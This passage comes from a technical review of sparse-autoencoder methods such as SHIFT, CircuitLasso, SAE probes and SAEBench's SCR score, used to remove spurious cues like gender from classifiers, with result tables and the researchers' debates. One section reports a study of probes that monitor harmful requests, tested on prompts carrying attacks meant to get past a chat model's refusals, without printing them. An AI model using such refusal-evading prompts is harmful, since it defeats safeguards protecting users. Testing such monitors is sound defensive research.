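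*Concept bottleneck probing* (CBP) is the only serious competitor in the table that, like SHIFT, uses no labels beyond the ambiguous set. Instead of removing irrelevant information, it restricts the classifier to relevant information. Marks and colleagues adapted it from a method for models that handle images and text. They wrote down 20 keywords for the two professions, such as "triage", "hospital", "tenure" and "dissertation". For each keyword, they took Pythia's activation vector at the last token and subtracted the average over all 20, to get a concept vector **c**<sub>i</sub>. A biography with averaged activations **x** then becomes a list of 20 similarities:

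$$z_i = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{c}_i}{\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\|\mathbf{c}_i\|}$$

A logistic regression trained to tell professors from nurses using only these 20 numbers raised worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 67.7%, without any SAE. But gender accuracy was still 60.1%, so the numbers still contained some information about gender. The keywords themselves are a likely source, since a language model may represent a word like "nurse" similarly to biographies of women.

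### Why the version with neurons failed

Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT on neurons, but gave up at the second step because they could interpret almost none of them. One neuron seemed to be active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly around capital letters or numbers. They couldn't tell from this pattern whether the neuron contributed to gender or to profession, so they had no basis for keeping it or switching it off.

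They resorted to a *neuron skyline*, which uses the balanced set to select 55 neurons by their effect on gender accuracy and sets them to their average values. Even with access to the balanced set, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%. They think this is because the neurons most involved in predicting gender also help predict profession, so removing gender information damages profession prediction.

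The comparison may be somewhat biased against neurons. In the agreement tests, neuron circuits needed far more nodes than feature circuits, so 55 neurons may have been too few. Using more neurons would not make them easier to interpret, though, and a method that relies on a person to judge each component fails if the person cannot tell what it does.

### Larger models

Marks and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, where they judged 43 of the circuit's 46 features irrelevant. Yin and colleagues later ran SHIFT on the same model and on Gemma-2-9B. Their SHIFT figures for Pythia match the earlier ones to the decimal, so only their Gemma results count as new evidence. Each cell gives profession, gender and worst-group accuracy:

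| | Gemma-2-2B (Marks and colleagues) | Gemma-2-2B (Yin and colleagues) | Gemma-2-9B (Yin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 67.7 / 81.9 / 18.2 | 69.6 / 79.5 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 78.2 / 23.4 |
| Random features ablated | 67.3 / 82.3 / 18.0 | – | – |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.2 / 50.1 / 86.7 | 90.1 / 50.2 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 50.0 / 91.5 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 / 51.5 / 50.0 | 72.8 / 51.6 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 52.8 / 67.9 |
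| SHIFT with retraining | 95.0 / 52.4 / 92.9 | 94.2 / 52.4 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 51.3 / 90.3 |
| Neuron skyline | 65.1 / 84.3 / 5.6 | – | – |
| Feature skyline | 80.8 / 53.7 / 56.7 | – | – |
| Oracle | 95.0 / 50.6 / 93.1 | 95.1 / 50.2 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 50.0 / 90.5 |

SHIFT works about as well on the Gemma models as on Pythia with retraining, but much worse without it. In Yin and colleagues' run on the 2B model, ablation alone raised profession accuracy by only 3 points, to 72.8%, and left worst-group accuracy at 43.7%. Retraining raised these to 94.2% and 92.4%.

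The feature skyline did only slightly better than SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B, so poor human judgement is not the main reason for the weak result. Even when labels guided the choice of features, the classifier still misclassified about one biography in five after 43 features of this circuit were zeroed.

In an early version of their paper, which covered only Pythia, Marks and colleagues wrote that the ablation step provided "the bulk of the improvement". Ablation does account for 80% of Pythia's total gain in worst-group accuracy. In their run on Gemma-2-2B, however, it accounts for 43% of the gain in worst-group accuracy and 30% of the gain in profession accuracy. The published version omits the claim and reports that the ablations damaged Gemma's performance but not Pythia's.

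These shares understate the effect of ablation, because retraining an unmodified classifier on the ambiguous set would only teach it the shortcut again. Ablation removed the bias on every model, lowering gender accuracy to between 51% and 54%, and the bias did not return after retraining. The classifier needed retraining to become good at telling professors from nurses.

### What the ablation damages

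On Gemma-2-2B, the ablation lowered accuracy even on male professors and female nurses, the two groups in the training data. By the formula above, accuracy on these groups fell from almost 100% to about 78% in Marks and colleagues' run. The removed features may have carried part of the intended signal, or the signal may have survived in the activations but been unusable by the old probe.

The recovery after retraining suggests that the signal about profession survived the removal. Refitting a linear probe cannot restore information the activations no longer contain, yet the refitted probe came within 0.2 points of the oracle in the worst group. The removal may still have deleted some information about profession if other features duplicated it.

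A toy classifier shows how a probe can fail when the signal is intact. Suppose one feature *w* is 1 for women and 0 for men, and another feature *n* is 1 for nurses and 0 for professors. Trained on the ambiguous set, the classifier might learn to answer "nurse" whenever this score is positive:

$$s = 3w + 0.5n - 1.5$$

Female nurses score 2 and male professors score −1.5, so the classifier makes no mistakes in training. Setting *w* to zero gives every nurse a score of −1 and every professor −1.5, so the classifier answers "professor" for everyone. Its profession accuracy is then 50% and its worst-group accuracy is zero, although its gender accuracy of exactly 50% looks like a perfect repair. The feature *n* still separates the professions perfectly, so retraining only has to give it more weight, for instance with the score 4*n* − 2.

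This is the same masking that can hide the intended signal from a circuit. Gemma may have been affected more because only 3 of the 46 features in its circuit were kept after inspection, compared with 12 of 67 in Pythia's, so its old probe had little left of what it had learned to use.

Gender accuracy alone is therefore a poor sign of success. A developer who lacks counterexamples also cannot measure worst-group accuracy, so they would not see how much the ablation had harmed groups missing from the data. They could still notice the drop in accuracy on male professors and female nurses, which is a reason to treat the optional fourth step as a standard part of the method.

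### When the dictionary lacks the right features

SHIFT can only ablate features that the SAE has learned, and general-purpose SAEs, which learn from a broad sample of text, tend to miss concepts that are rare in it. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tested whether an SAE specialised to the subject of the classifier would do better. Starting from five example biographies, they used a search system to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text from The Pile, a large public collection, and trained Pythia-70M's existing SAEs further on the retrieved text.

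The specialised SAEs had more features active on the task, 908 compared with 602, and accounted for some of what the general SAEs had left in their error terms. Muhamed and colleagues also tried shrinking the SAEs to an eighth of their width, to imitate a dictionary with many features missing:

| Pythia-70M | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| General SAE | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
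| Specialised SAE | 90.2 | 53.4 | 88.5 |
| General SAE, retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Specialised SAE, retrained | 93.4 | 51.9 | 89.5 |
| Shrunken general SAE | 80.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 |
| Shrunken specialised SAE | 89.6 | 52.2 | 78.8 |
| Shrunken general SAE, retrained | 80.0 | 68.8 | 57.1 |
| Shrunken specialised SAE, retrained | 93.2 | 52.1 | 88.5 |

Here "retrained" refers to the probe. Specialising the SAEs raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points without retraining, but by only half a point with retraining. For a developer who plans to retrain anyway, a full-sized general SAE was good enough on this task.

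With the general version of the shrunken SAEs, gender accuracy stayed near 68%, and retraining did not help. Gender information that the features missed remained in the error terms, where SHIFT could not remove it, so the probe could still use it. Specialising the shrunken SAEs fixed almost all of the problem. A full-sized SAE could have the same problem with a cue that is rare in ordinary text, and a person inspecting the circuit would find no feature for it.

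Part of the 12.5-point gain could come from how the features were chosen. Muhamed and colleagues used labels, rather than human judgement, to rank the features by their effect on gender accuracy, and tried ablating between 1 and 200 of them to find the best number. Yet their figures for the general SAE are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained by judging 55 features by hand. If they took those figures from the earlier paper, the comparison also reflects the different ways of choosing features.

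### Methods that come close

SHIFT's advantage over concept bottleneck probing (CBP) shrinks as models get larger. In the worst group, SHIFT with retraining is ahead by 21 points on Pythia-70M and by about 6 on Gemma-2-2B, but it is about 1 point behind on Gemma-2-9B. Without retraining, SHIFT does far worse than CBP on both Gemma models.

Yin and colleagues also tested *k*-sparse probing, which fits a linear probe that uses only a small number *k* of inputs. They applied it to SAE features after zeroing the irrelevant ones. Its worst-group accuracy was 70.0% on Pythia, 87.5% on Gemma-2-2B and 91.0% on Gemma-2-9B, within 2.5 points of CBP on each model. The reported accuracies for *k*-sparse probing are all multiples of 0.5 points, so they may be rounded.

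On the 9B model, CBP, *k*-sparse probing and SHIFT with retraining all have worst-group accuracies between 90% and 92%, as does the oracle. Yin and colleagues give no margins of error. The task no longer separates these methods at that size, so their ranking means little.

CBP needs someone who can describe the intended signal in a list of words, which is easy for telling nurses from professors but could be hard for a task such as judging whether an answer is helpful. It also never shows what the spurious cue was. SHIFT shows a person the cue, and they can recognise it as irrelevant without having thought of it beforehand. A developer who wants to know what went wrong therefore has reason to prefer SHIFT, but one who only wants an accurate classifier has little reason to on a task like this one.

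### Replacing interventions with regression

SHIFT's circuit takes many passes through the language model to compute. Yin and colleagues propose a cheaper way of finding the features, called CircuitLasso. It records the activations in a single forward pass for each text and then uses *lasso* regression, a form of linear regression that pushes most of its coefficients to zero. To find links between features at an earlier location *i* and a later location *j*, it predicts one set from the other:

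$$\hat{A}_{i,j} = \arg\min_{A}\ \|Z_j - A^{\top}Z_i\|_F^2 + \lambda\|A\|_1$$

The matrices *Z* hold the feature activations for all the texts, averaged over tokens. A nonzero entry in *A* marks a link. Later layers cannot influence earlier ones, so the direction of each link is known in advance.

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on small models with known circuits, using ordinary model components instead of SAE features. Its circuits differed from the true ones by 3.2 links on average, compared with 3.0 for a gradient-based method, but CircuitLasso took a third of the time. Most of the errors in both methods were missing links.

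Regression can link features that occur together even when neither causes the other. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self", probably because the two often appeared in the same example sentences. Yin and colleagues warn against reading the coefficients as exact causal effects.

For the biographies they used a much simpler version, with a single layer and no circuit in the usual sense. It trains a sparse linear classifier to predict the profession label *y* directly from the SAE features:

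$$\hat{A}_{y} = \arg\min_{A}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(y, A^{\top}Z) + \lambda\|A\|_1$$

A person then looks at the features with the largest coefficients, identifies those related to gender and sets them to zero. Here the coefficients are the classifier's own weights, so a large weight on an active feature affects the answer, and the problem of correlation and causation does not arise in the same way.

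SHIFT adds the remaining features back together and runs the rest of the language model on the result. CircuitLasso passes the remaining features directly to the classifier without the SAE's error terms, so the classifier can't use any gender information those terms contain.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features selected, SHIFT | 49 | 65 | 71 |
| Features selected, CircuitLasso | 41 | 55 | 59 |
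| Seconds with retraining, SHIFT | 356.3 | 476.8 | 1,056.0 |
| Seconds with retraining, CircuitLasso | 61.9 | 72.5 | 125.2 |
| Profession accuracy of CircuitLasso, before / after retraining | 90.5 / 94.2 | 77.5 / 95.1 | 81.5 / 96.9 |
| Gender accuracy of CircuitLasso, before / after retraining | 50.1 / 50.6 | 50.7 / 52.8 | 50.3 / 50.5 |
| Worst-group accuracy of CircuitLasso, before / after retraining | 75.8 / 88.7 | 50.5 / 92.9 | 69.8 / 91.5 |

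CircuitLasso performs about as well as SHIFT in 12–17% of the computing time. Yin and colleagues attribute its slightly higher accuracy to working directly on the features rather than to the circuit.

CircuitLasso also loses accuracy on the Gemma models until the classifier is retrained. No language model layers run after its ablation, so disruption to later layers cannot be the cause. This fits the explanation that a classifier trained on the ambiguous set gives too little weight to the intended signal.

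### The cost of human inspection

The runtimes don't include the time a person spends interpreting features, which is probably longer than the computation. Suppose each selected feature takes one minute to inspect. On Gemma-2-9B, SHIFT would need 71 minutes of inspection and 18 minutes of computation, while CircuitLasso would need 59 minutes of inspection and 2 minutes of computation. The whole job would take 69% as long with CircuitLasso, although its computation takes only 12% as long. At this rate, almost half of the time saved would come from having fewer features to inspect.

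The need to inspect features also limits the method. Marks and colleagues note that a feature's label may depend on the person labelling it and on the task. In Gemma-2-2B, they found features that are active mainly on the marker at the start of every text. Some of these strongly affect the model's output, but they could not interpret them, so they excluded them from the inspection and left them switched on. Later studies had a language model judge the features instead of a person, which saves time but does not make obscure features easier to interpret.

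The biographies were also a favourable case for a human judge. Marks and colleagues chose the data because they knew that gender was the cue, so the experiment did not test whether a person would recognise an unsuspected cue. Gender is also easy to spot because much of the signal is in pronouns and names. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the task is too simple to validate the method, because an SAE that had learned only features for particular words would pass it, and then deleting the gendered words might work just as well.

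## Would simpler methods do as well?

### Deleting the gendered words

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* supports its criticism of the biography task with two experiments. One splits SHIFT's ablation into parts, and the other replaces the ablation with word deletion.

Ten of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues ablated in Pythia-70M belong to the SAE on the token embeddings. An embedding depends only on the token, so a feature there can respond to "she" or "Mrs" but not to what a sentence means. Ablating only these ten gave 85.6% accuracy on the balanced set and 72.3% in the worst group, close to the 88.5% and 76% that SHIFT reached with all 55 before retraining. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

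The original classifier's worst-group accuracy was 24.4%. Measured from that baseline, ablating the ten embedding features alone gives 93% of the gain from ablating all 55, and ablating the other 45 alone gives 66%. These shares add up to far more than 100%, probably because most of the gender information enters through a few words and then passes through the later layers, so ablation can block it in either place. The result for the 45 later features therefore doesn't show that SHIFT removed anything more abstract than information about whether certain words are present.

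The other experiment uses no SAE. It deletes pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the ambiguous set and trains a new probe on the remaining text. With activations from layer 1, near the start of Pythia-70M, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% in the worst group, matching SHIFT after retraining. With layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, it reached 86.5% accuracy, more than 6 points below SHIFT. The method therefore matches SHIFT only with the right choice of layer, and a developer who had only the ambiguous set could not have measured which layer was better. First names also stayed in the text, and later layers may extract more gender information from them.

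For one other model, even the first layer was unnecessary. A linear probe with weights **w** on the average of a text's *T* token embeddings **e**<sub>*t*</sub> computes

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{e}_t = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}_t$$

so every token adds a fixed score, whatever the words around it. Trained on the ambiguous set without the gendered words, such a probe was 92.7% accurate on the balanced set. The oracle version reached 89%. The order of those two figures is odd, and it suggests that differences of a few points between single training runs mean little here. But telling nurses from professors clearly takes little more than a weighted word count.

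The post treats this as a weakness of the dataset rather than of SHIFT. It recommends tests, such as detecting deception, in which the model has to infer the intended signal from the whole text, with word deletion and linear probes as standard baselines.

Sam Marks, SHIFT's lead author, replied under the post and conceded its main point, that SHIFT doesn't beat simpler methods on this task. Marks distinguished this from whether the method works as intended, which the experiment also tested. SHIFT could have failed that test if the ablations had left enough gender information for the retrained probe to relearn the shortcut, but it didn't.

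Marks also rejects the defence that word deletion would obviously fail on harder tasks while nothing suggests SHIFT would. If SHIFT succeeded here only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, it might fail wherever deletion fails. Marks considers the results without embedding features very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally, and thinks only further tests can settle the matter. Marks does claim one smaller advantage for SHIFT. It can expose a cue that nobody had noticed, whereas someone who deletes words has to know which ones to delete.

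### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Any method can look better or worse than it is on a single dataset. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets to test whether probes built on SAE features beat probes built directly on activations, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. Each dataset has a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a tweet sounds happy. The researchers expected features to help most when training data are poor, because a probe limited to meaningful concepts has fewer ways to go wrong.

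For each feature, they took the difference between its average activation on the positive training examples *T*<sub>1</sub> and on the negative ones *T*<sub>0</sub>:

$$d_i = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j\in T_1} f_i(\mathbf{x}_j)-\frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j\in T_0} f_i(\mathbf{x}_j)\right|$$

The sparse-feature method was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features with the largest *d<sub>i</sub>*. The ordinary methods were logistic regression on the raw activations, regression on their principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

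To imitate a practitioner choosing among methods, the researchers picked the one that did best on validation data for each dataset and recorded its score on test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

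| Condition | What varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 1,024 balanced examples | Best on validation data for 14 of 113 datasets; average test score slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | No average improvement |
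| Covariate shift | Altered test prompts on 8 datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

Under label noise and covariate shift, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so the researchers directly compared one SAE probe with logistic regression.

Covariate shift, a change in the kind of input, comes closest to the problem of shortcuts. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then in French translations. The best single feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French, because it was active on the English phrase but not at all on the French one. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it missed the French phrase.

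The researchers also tried something close to SHIFT on three of these tasks. A language model ranked the eight strongest features by relevance, and the researchers dropped the least relevant ones. In the "living room" task, for example, they dropped a feature for equipment in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on altered prompts by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while all eight seemed necessary on the third. These gains were small compared with the overall drop in performance. The SAE probes failed mostly because relevant features stopped working on the new inputs, and removing irrelevant features cannot fix that.

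An apparent advantage for SAE probes can come partly from an unequal comparison. Probes usually use only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use each feature's maximum over all tokens, but kept the ordinary probes on one token, the share of datasets on which the SAE probes did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, through learned weights on the tokens.

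### Finding cues and wrong labels

SAE features looked more useful for inspecting the datasets themselves. In one dataset, texts are labelled by whether a person or ChatGPT wrote them. A single feature reached an AUC of 0.82, yet it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ChatGPT's texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a probe could do well on this dataset without learning anything about style.

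They then found the same cue without an SAE. They ran the ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it was most active on punctuation.

The other example concerns CoLA, a standard collection of sentences that people have labelled as grammatical or not. One feature appeared to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with the label did look ungrammatical. Three language models then classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the label on 25% of them. Logistic regression had flagged similar sentences, so someone using it would also have had reason to suspect the labels.

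Simpler methods came closer to matching the SAE on the punctuation cue than on the labels. On sentences where the majority vote contradicted the CoLA label, the single feature agreed with the vote more often than a probe on 128 features did, and the probe agreed considerably more often than logistic regression. This is probably because a probe trained on wrong labels learns to reproduce some of the errors, whereas the SAE was trained without the labels.

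In both examples, the researchers used the SAE first and already knew what to look for when they found the simpler method. That method also shows only what the probe as a whole responds to most. If a dataset contains several cues, the strongest could hide a weaker one, while an SAE lists them separately.

Feature labels can be misleading. The best feature for recognising places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone judging relevance by that description would have discarded the feature, even though it carried the intended signal.

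### Harmful requests in unfamiliar prompts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test on a practical task, detecting whether a user is asking a chat model for help with something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some harmful prompts included text meant to get past the model's refusals, and the test set used such attacks that were absent from training. The researchers also made harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words a passage contained.

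One argument for probing only a few sparse features is that enough training data averages out random noise but not spurious cues. A probe on all the activations can combine many faint cues, whereas a probe limited to a few features should rely on the main concepts, such as danger or violence, and so work better on new prompts.

An ordinary linear probe generalized better than probes on SAE features, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single feature could not fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

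Part of the trouble was that the SAE discarded information, which mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. Compared with a linear probe trained on the original activations, one trained on the SAE's reconstruction, with every feature available, scored 0.0018 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues offer further explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs may have learned those concepts badly or missed some. Spurious cues may also have features of their own, and limiting how many features a probe can use doesn't prevent it from choosing those. On the ambiguous biographies, for example, a probe limited to one feature could just as well pick the one for "she".

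The SAEs did help before the main experiment. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which appeared only in the harmless prompts. The team removed this and other formatting differences, so the linear probe trained on data the SAEs had helped clean. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the comparison against SAEs. They are unsure whether they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone, though they think the method of Kantamneni and colleagues would probably have worked. The team nevertheless made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, citing the main experiment's result and other groups' negative findings.

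In a discussion of the post, Marks objected that the experiment is weak evidence of how well SAEs work, because even a perfect SAE, with a clear feature for every concept, might not produce sparse probes that generalise better. In Marks's view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, and there was never a strong reason to expect interpretability to help with that. Marks would consider the test fair if a person chose which features a probe may use, based on their understanding of those features.

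Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, answered that the team had drawn its conclusion from several failures, not only this one. He added that a tool justified on practical grounds should work on tasks people care about, and that such a large gap suggests the SAEs had not found the right concepts. The result is good evidence against using sparse SAE probes as monitors, but weak evidence about SHIFT, which depends on human judgement. The probing experiments came closest to Marks's fair test when a language model did the pruning, and that helped only a little.

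### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng and colleagues try to reconcile such failures with the successes by distinguishing between tasks that start with a known concept and tasks that look for an unknown one. Detecting harmful intent and steering a model towards flattery both start with a known concept. Finding out which concepts predict clicks on a headline means looking for unknown ones. An unknown concept may be as ordinary as surprise or a question mark, as long as the researcher could not have said beforehand that it would be the answer.

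SAEs should do better at discovering unknown cues than at detecting known ones, for two reasons. When a cue is known, a probe can train directly on the model's activations, which hold more information than an SAE's reconstruction of them. An unreliable feature also does less harm in discovery. Once a feature has suggested that punctuation predicts the label, a researcher can count full stops without using the SAE. But if the feature itself is the detector and it misses half the cases, no later step corrects the error.

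The probing results fit this well. SAEs did worse than simpler methods when the concept was given, but they helped find the punctuation, the question marks and the CoLA errors. SHIFT fits less well because it involves both finding a cue and acting on a known one. Its circuit may reveal a cue, but its ablation acts on a concept that a person has already named. On layer 4 of Pythia-70M, that ablation followed by retraining did better than deleting the gendered words.

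In the discussion of the DeepMind results, Marks doubts that interpretability helps much in discovering the gender cue, and attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated. Marks is more impressed that SHIFT can remove the cue by ablation, once it is known, without labelled data that isolate gender. One reply questions whether developers would often lack such data, since they could put the same effort into creating some.

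The results in these cases may depend more on whether the labels can be trusted than on whether the concept is known. The ordinary probes did better where the training labels marked the target concept correctly, or where the errors were random and tended to cancel out. The SAE feature did better on the mislabelled CoLA sentences, and SHIFT worked on the ambiguous set, where every label is correct but the labels cannot separate profession from gender. A method that learned only from the labels would have learned the wrong thing in both cases. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and Peng and colleagues allow that SAEs may prove useful on known concepts.

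### Language models as the simpler method

For discovery, the obvious rival by 2026 is a language model that reads the data and reports what it notices. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the two. They ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B, recorded which of about 65,000 SAE features were active, and looked for pairs of features that occur together more often than chance. Their measure, normalised pointwise mutual information, is

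$$\text{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

where *p*(*i*, *j*) is the share of texts in which both features are active. It is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that always appear together. To skip obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", they kept only pairs whose labels differ in meaning.

In one test, ten texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian full of emojis or baseball rules in slang, were hidden among 990 ordinary ones. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) method recovered the correlations. A language model asked to list correlations found them in only some runs, depending on the order of the texts. In a separate task, describing how two datasets differ, the SAE method found larger differences at one-eighth to one-half of the cost.

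This is the clearest case of SAEs beating a simpler method at discovery, but the simpler method was weak. Jiang and colleagues mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive model from 2025, and gave it up to 1,000 texts in a single request. A stronger model that could write and run its own checks might do much better. The SAE method also requires someone to look through a long list of feature pairs, and it finds regularities in data, which a classifier trained on those data may or may not use. Jiang and colleagues did trace one regularity to a model's behaviour. They found that maths prompts in a particular format lead Tulu-3, an open chat model, to write "I hope it is correct", which it learned from its training data.

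Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give the language model a more structured job and use no SAE. The model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of code that tests whether a text has the pattern. The method then keeps patterns that are statistically associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. To check whether the classifier uses pattern *b*, it looks at examples where the pattern is present but the associated label *y<sub>k</sub>* is wrong, and measures how often the classifier predicts that label anyway:

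$$r_{\text{present}} = P\big(\hat{y}=y_k \,\big|\, b(x)=1,\ y\neq y_k\big)$$

If this rate is higher than the rate without the pattern, a language model edits the pattern out of some texts while preserving their meaning. The cue counts as a shortcut only if the classifier's probability for *y<sub>k</sub>* then falls. To repair the classifier, the same code sorts the training examples into groups, and the classifier's last layer is retrained on an equal number of examples from each group.

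On the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, the method rediscovered word overlap and negation as cues without anyone specifying them in advance. Of ten candidate patterns, the classifier BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Statistics on the dataset alone could not have revealed this difference. Repair raised accuracy on McCoy and colleagues' test sentences by up to 12.6 points. On a set of online comments where mentions of demographic groups act as a cue for toxicity, worst-group accuracy reached 70.1%, the same as with group labels written by people.

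UNMASK therefore weakens the claim that finding an unnamed cue requires looking inside the model. But it needs counterexamples, which SHIFT does not need. In the ambiguous set, almost no biography contains "she" and carries the label "professor", so there are almost no examples for computing *r*<sub>present</sub> and no balanced group for retraining. The cue must also be expressible as a line of code that runs on the text, which is easy for "contains the word *never*" but much harder for a flattering tone.

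## Do sparse autoencoders separate the cue from the intended signal?

SHIFT works only if the cue and the intended signal have separate features. If one feature represents both, a person would be wrong to judge it either relevant or irrelevant.

A toy example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that a model's activations contain a direction **g** for women and a direction **n** for nurses, both of length one and at right angles to each other. A good dictionary has one feature for each. A poor one has a single feature, which points halfway between them. Ablating the merged feature has these effects:

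| Biography | Activations before | Activations after |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | **g** + **n** | 0 |
| Male nurse | **n** | ½**n** − ½**g** |
| Female professor | **g** | ½**g** − ½**n** |
| Male professor | 0 | 0 |

Female nurses and male professors are now identical, and they are the only two groups in the ambiguous set, so retraining the classifier would achieve nothing. Retraining did work in the biography experiments, so those SAEs must have separated gender from profession much better than this. Other SAEs and other cues need to be tested separately.

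### A score for separation

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of an SAE, called *Spurious Correlation Removal* (SCR). *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) included SCR as one of eight measures in a suite that researchers now commonly use to compare SAEs.

SCR uses two collections of text in which every item has two labels. The biographies have a profession and a gender, and a set of Amazon reviews has a product category and a sentiment. SAEBench takes four pairs of classes from each, such as surgeons and psychologists, or books and CDs. For each pair, the test trains a linear classifier on a set where the two labels coincide perfectly. It then ranks the SAE's features by their effect on a probe for a concept *c*:

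$$I(i,c) = (\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_c)\,\big(\bar f_i^{\,+}-\bar f_i^{\,-}\big)$$

The first factor is how much one unit of feature *i* changes the probe's score, given the feature's direction **v**<sub>i</sub> and the probe's weights **w**<sub>c</sub>. The second is the feature's average activation on texts with the concept minus its average on texts without it. A feature that is equally active on both kinds of text scores zero, even if it could strongly influence the probe.

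The test ablates the *N* highest-ranked features for the cue and measures the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the ablation recovers:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}$$

A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the classifier does as well as one trained on balanced data. For the SHIFT experiment on Pythia-70M, before retraining, the score is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. For Marks and colleagues' run on Gemma-2-2B, it is (76.0 − 67.7) / (95.0 − 67.7) = 0.30.

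These two figures are not strictly SCR scores. Marks and colleagues ablated however many features they judged irrelevant, from SAEs throughout the model. SCR tests one SAE at a time and fixes the number of features, *N*, in advance. SAEBench tries values of *N* from 5 to 500 and bases its main results on 20, which is few enough for a person to inspect.

The result also depends on how much the classifier relied on the cue before ablation. The classifiers that Karvonen and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B for the 2024 paper mostly used profession. For professors and nurses, accuracy was 86% on profession and 64% on gender. The researchers therefore ablated profession features to recover gender, which raised gender accuracy to 83% and lowered profession accuracy to 65%. Marks and colleagues' classifier, trained on the same model and the same two professions, had relied more on gender. Karvonen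 and colleagues found that training batch size affected how much a classifier relied on gender. SCR therefore measures whether an SAE separates two labels, but a classifier trained under other settings might not use the ablated label as a shortcut.

### Replacing the person who judges relevance

The 2024 paper uses two methods to choose which features to ablate. The first imitates SHIFT. It ranks features by their effect on the biased classifier, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then judges which are relevant. For each feature, the model receives the five passages that activate the feature most, out of 10,000 samples of web text, and the words that the feature makes more likely. It rates the feature's connection to each concept from 0 to 4.

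The judge often gave 0 to features that did have a connection, so the researchers counted any score of 1 or more as related. They labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the instructions where the judge disagreed with their labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If chance agreement were 50%, the judge and the researchers would have agreed on 72% and 79% of features. These kappa values may be too high, because the researchers seem to have measured agreement on the same examples they used to revise the instructions.

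The second way omits the judge and ranks features by their effect on a probe trained to predict the cue itself. Across SAEs, SCR scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81. *SAEBench* uses only the second way, to avoid the cost and possible biases of a language model. It reports that the chosen features were interpretable and matched the concepts well when checked by people and language models.

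Using a gender probe is a reasonable simplification for comparing SAEs, but it removes the step that made SHIFT useful without counterexamples, since the probe needs separate gender labels. A high SCR score therefore means that someone who already knows the cue could remove it with a few features. The score does not measure whether a person or a language model would recognise those features as irrelevant, and agreement of 0.44 on gender, an unusually easy cue to spot, is not very reassuring.

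### Targeted Probe Perturbation

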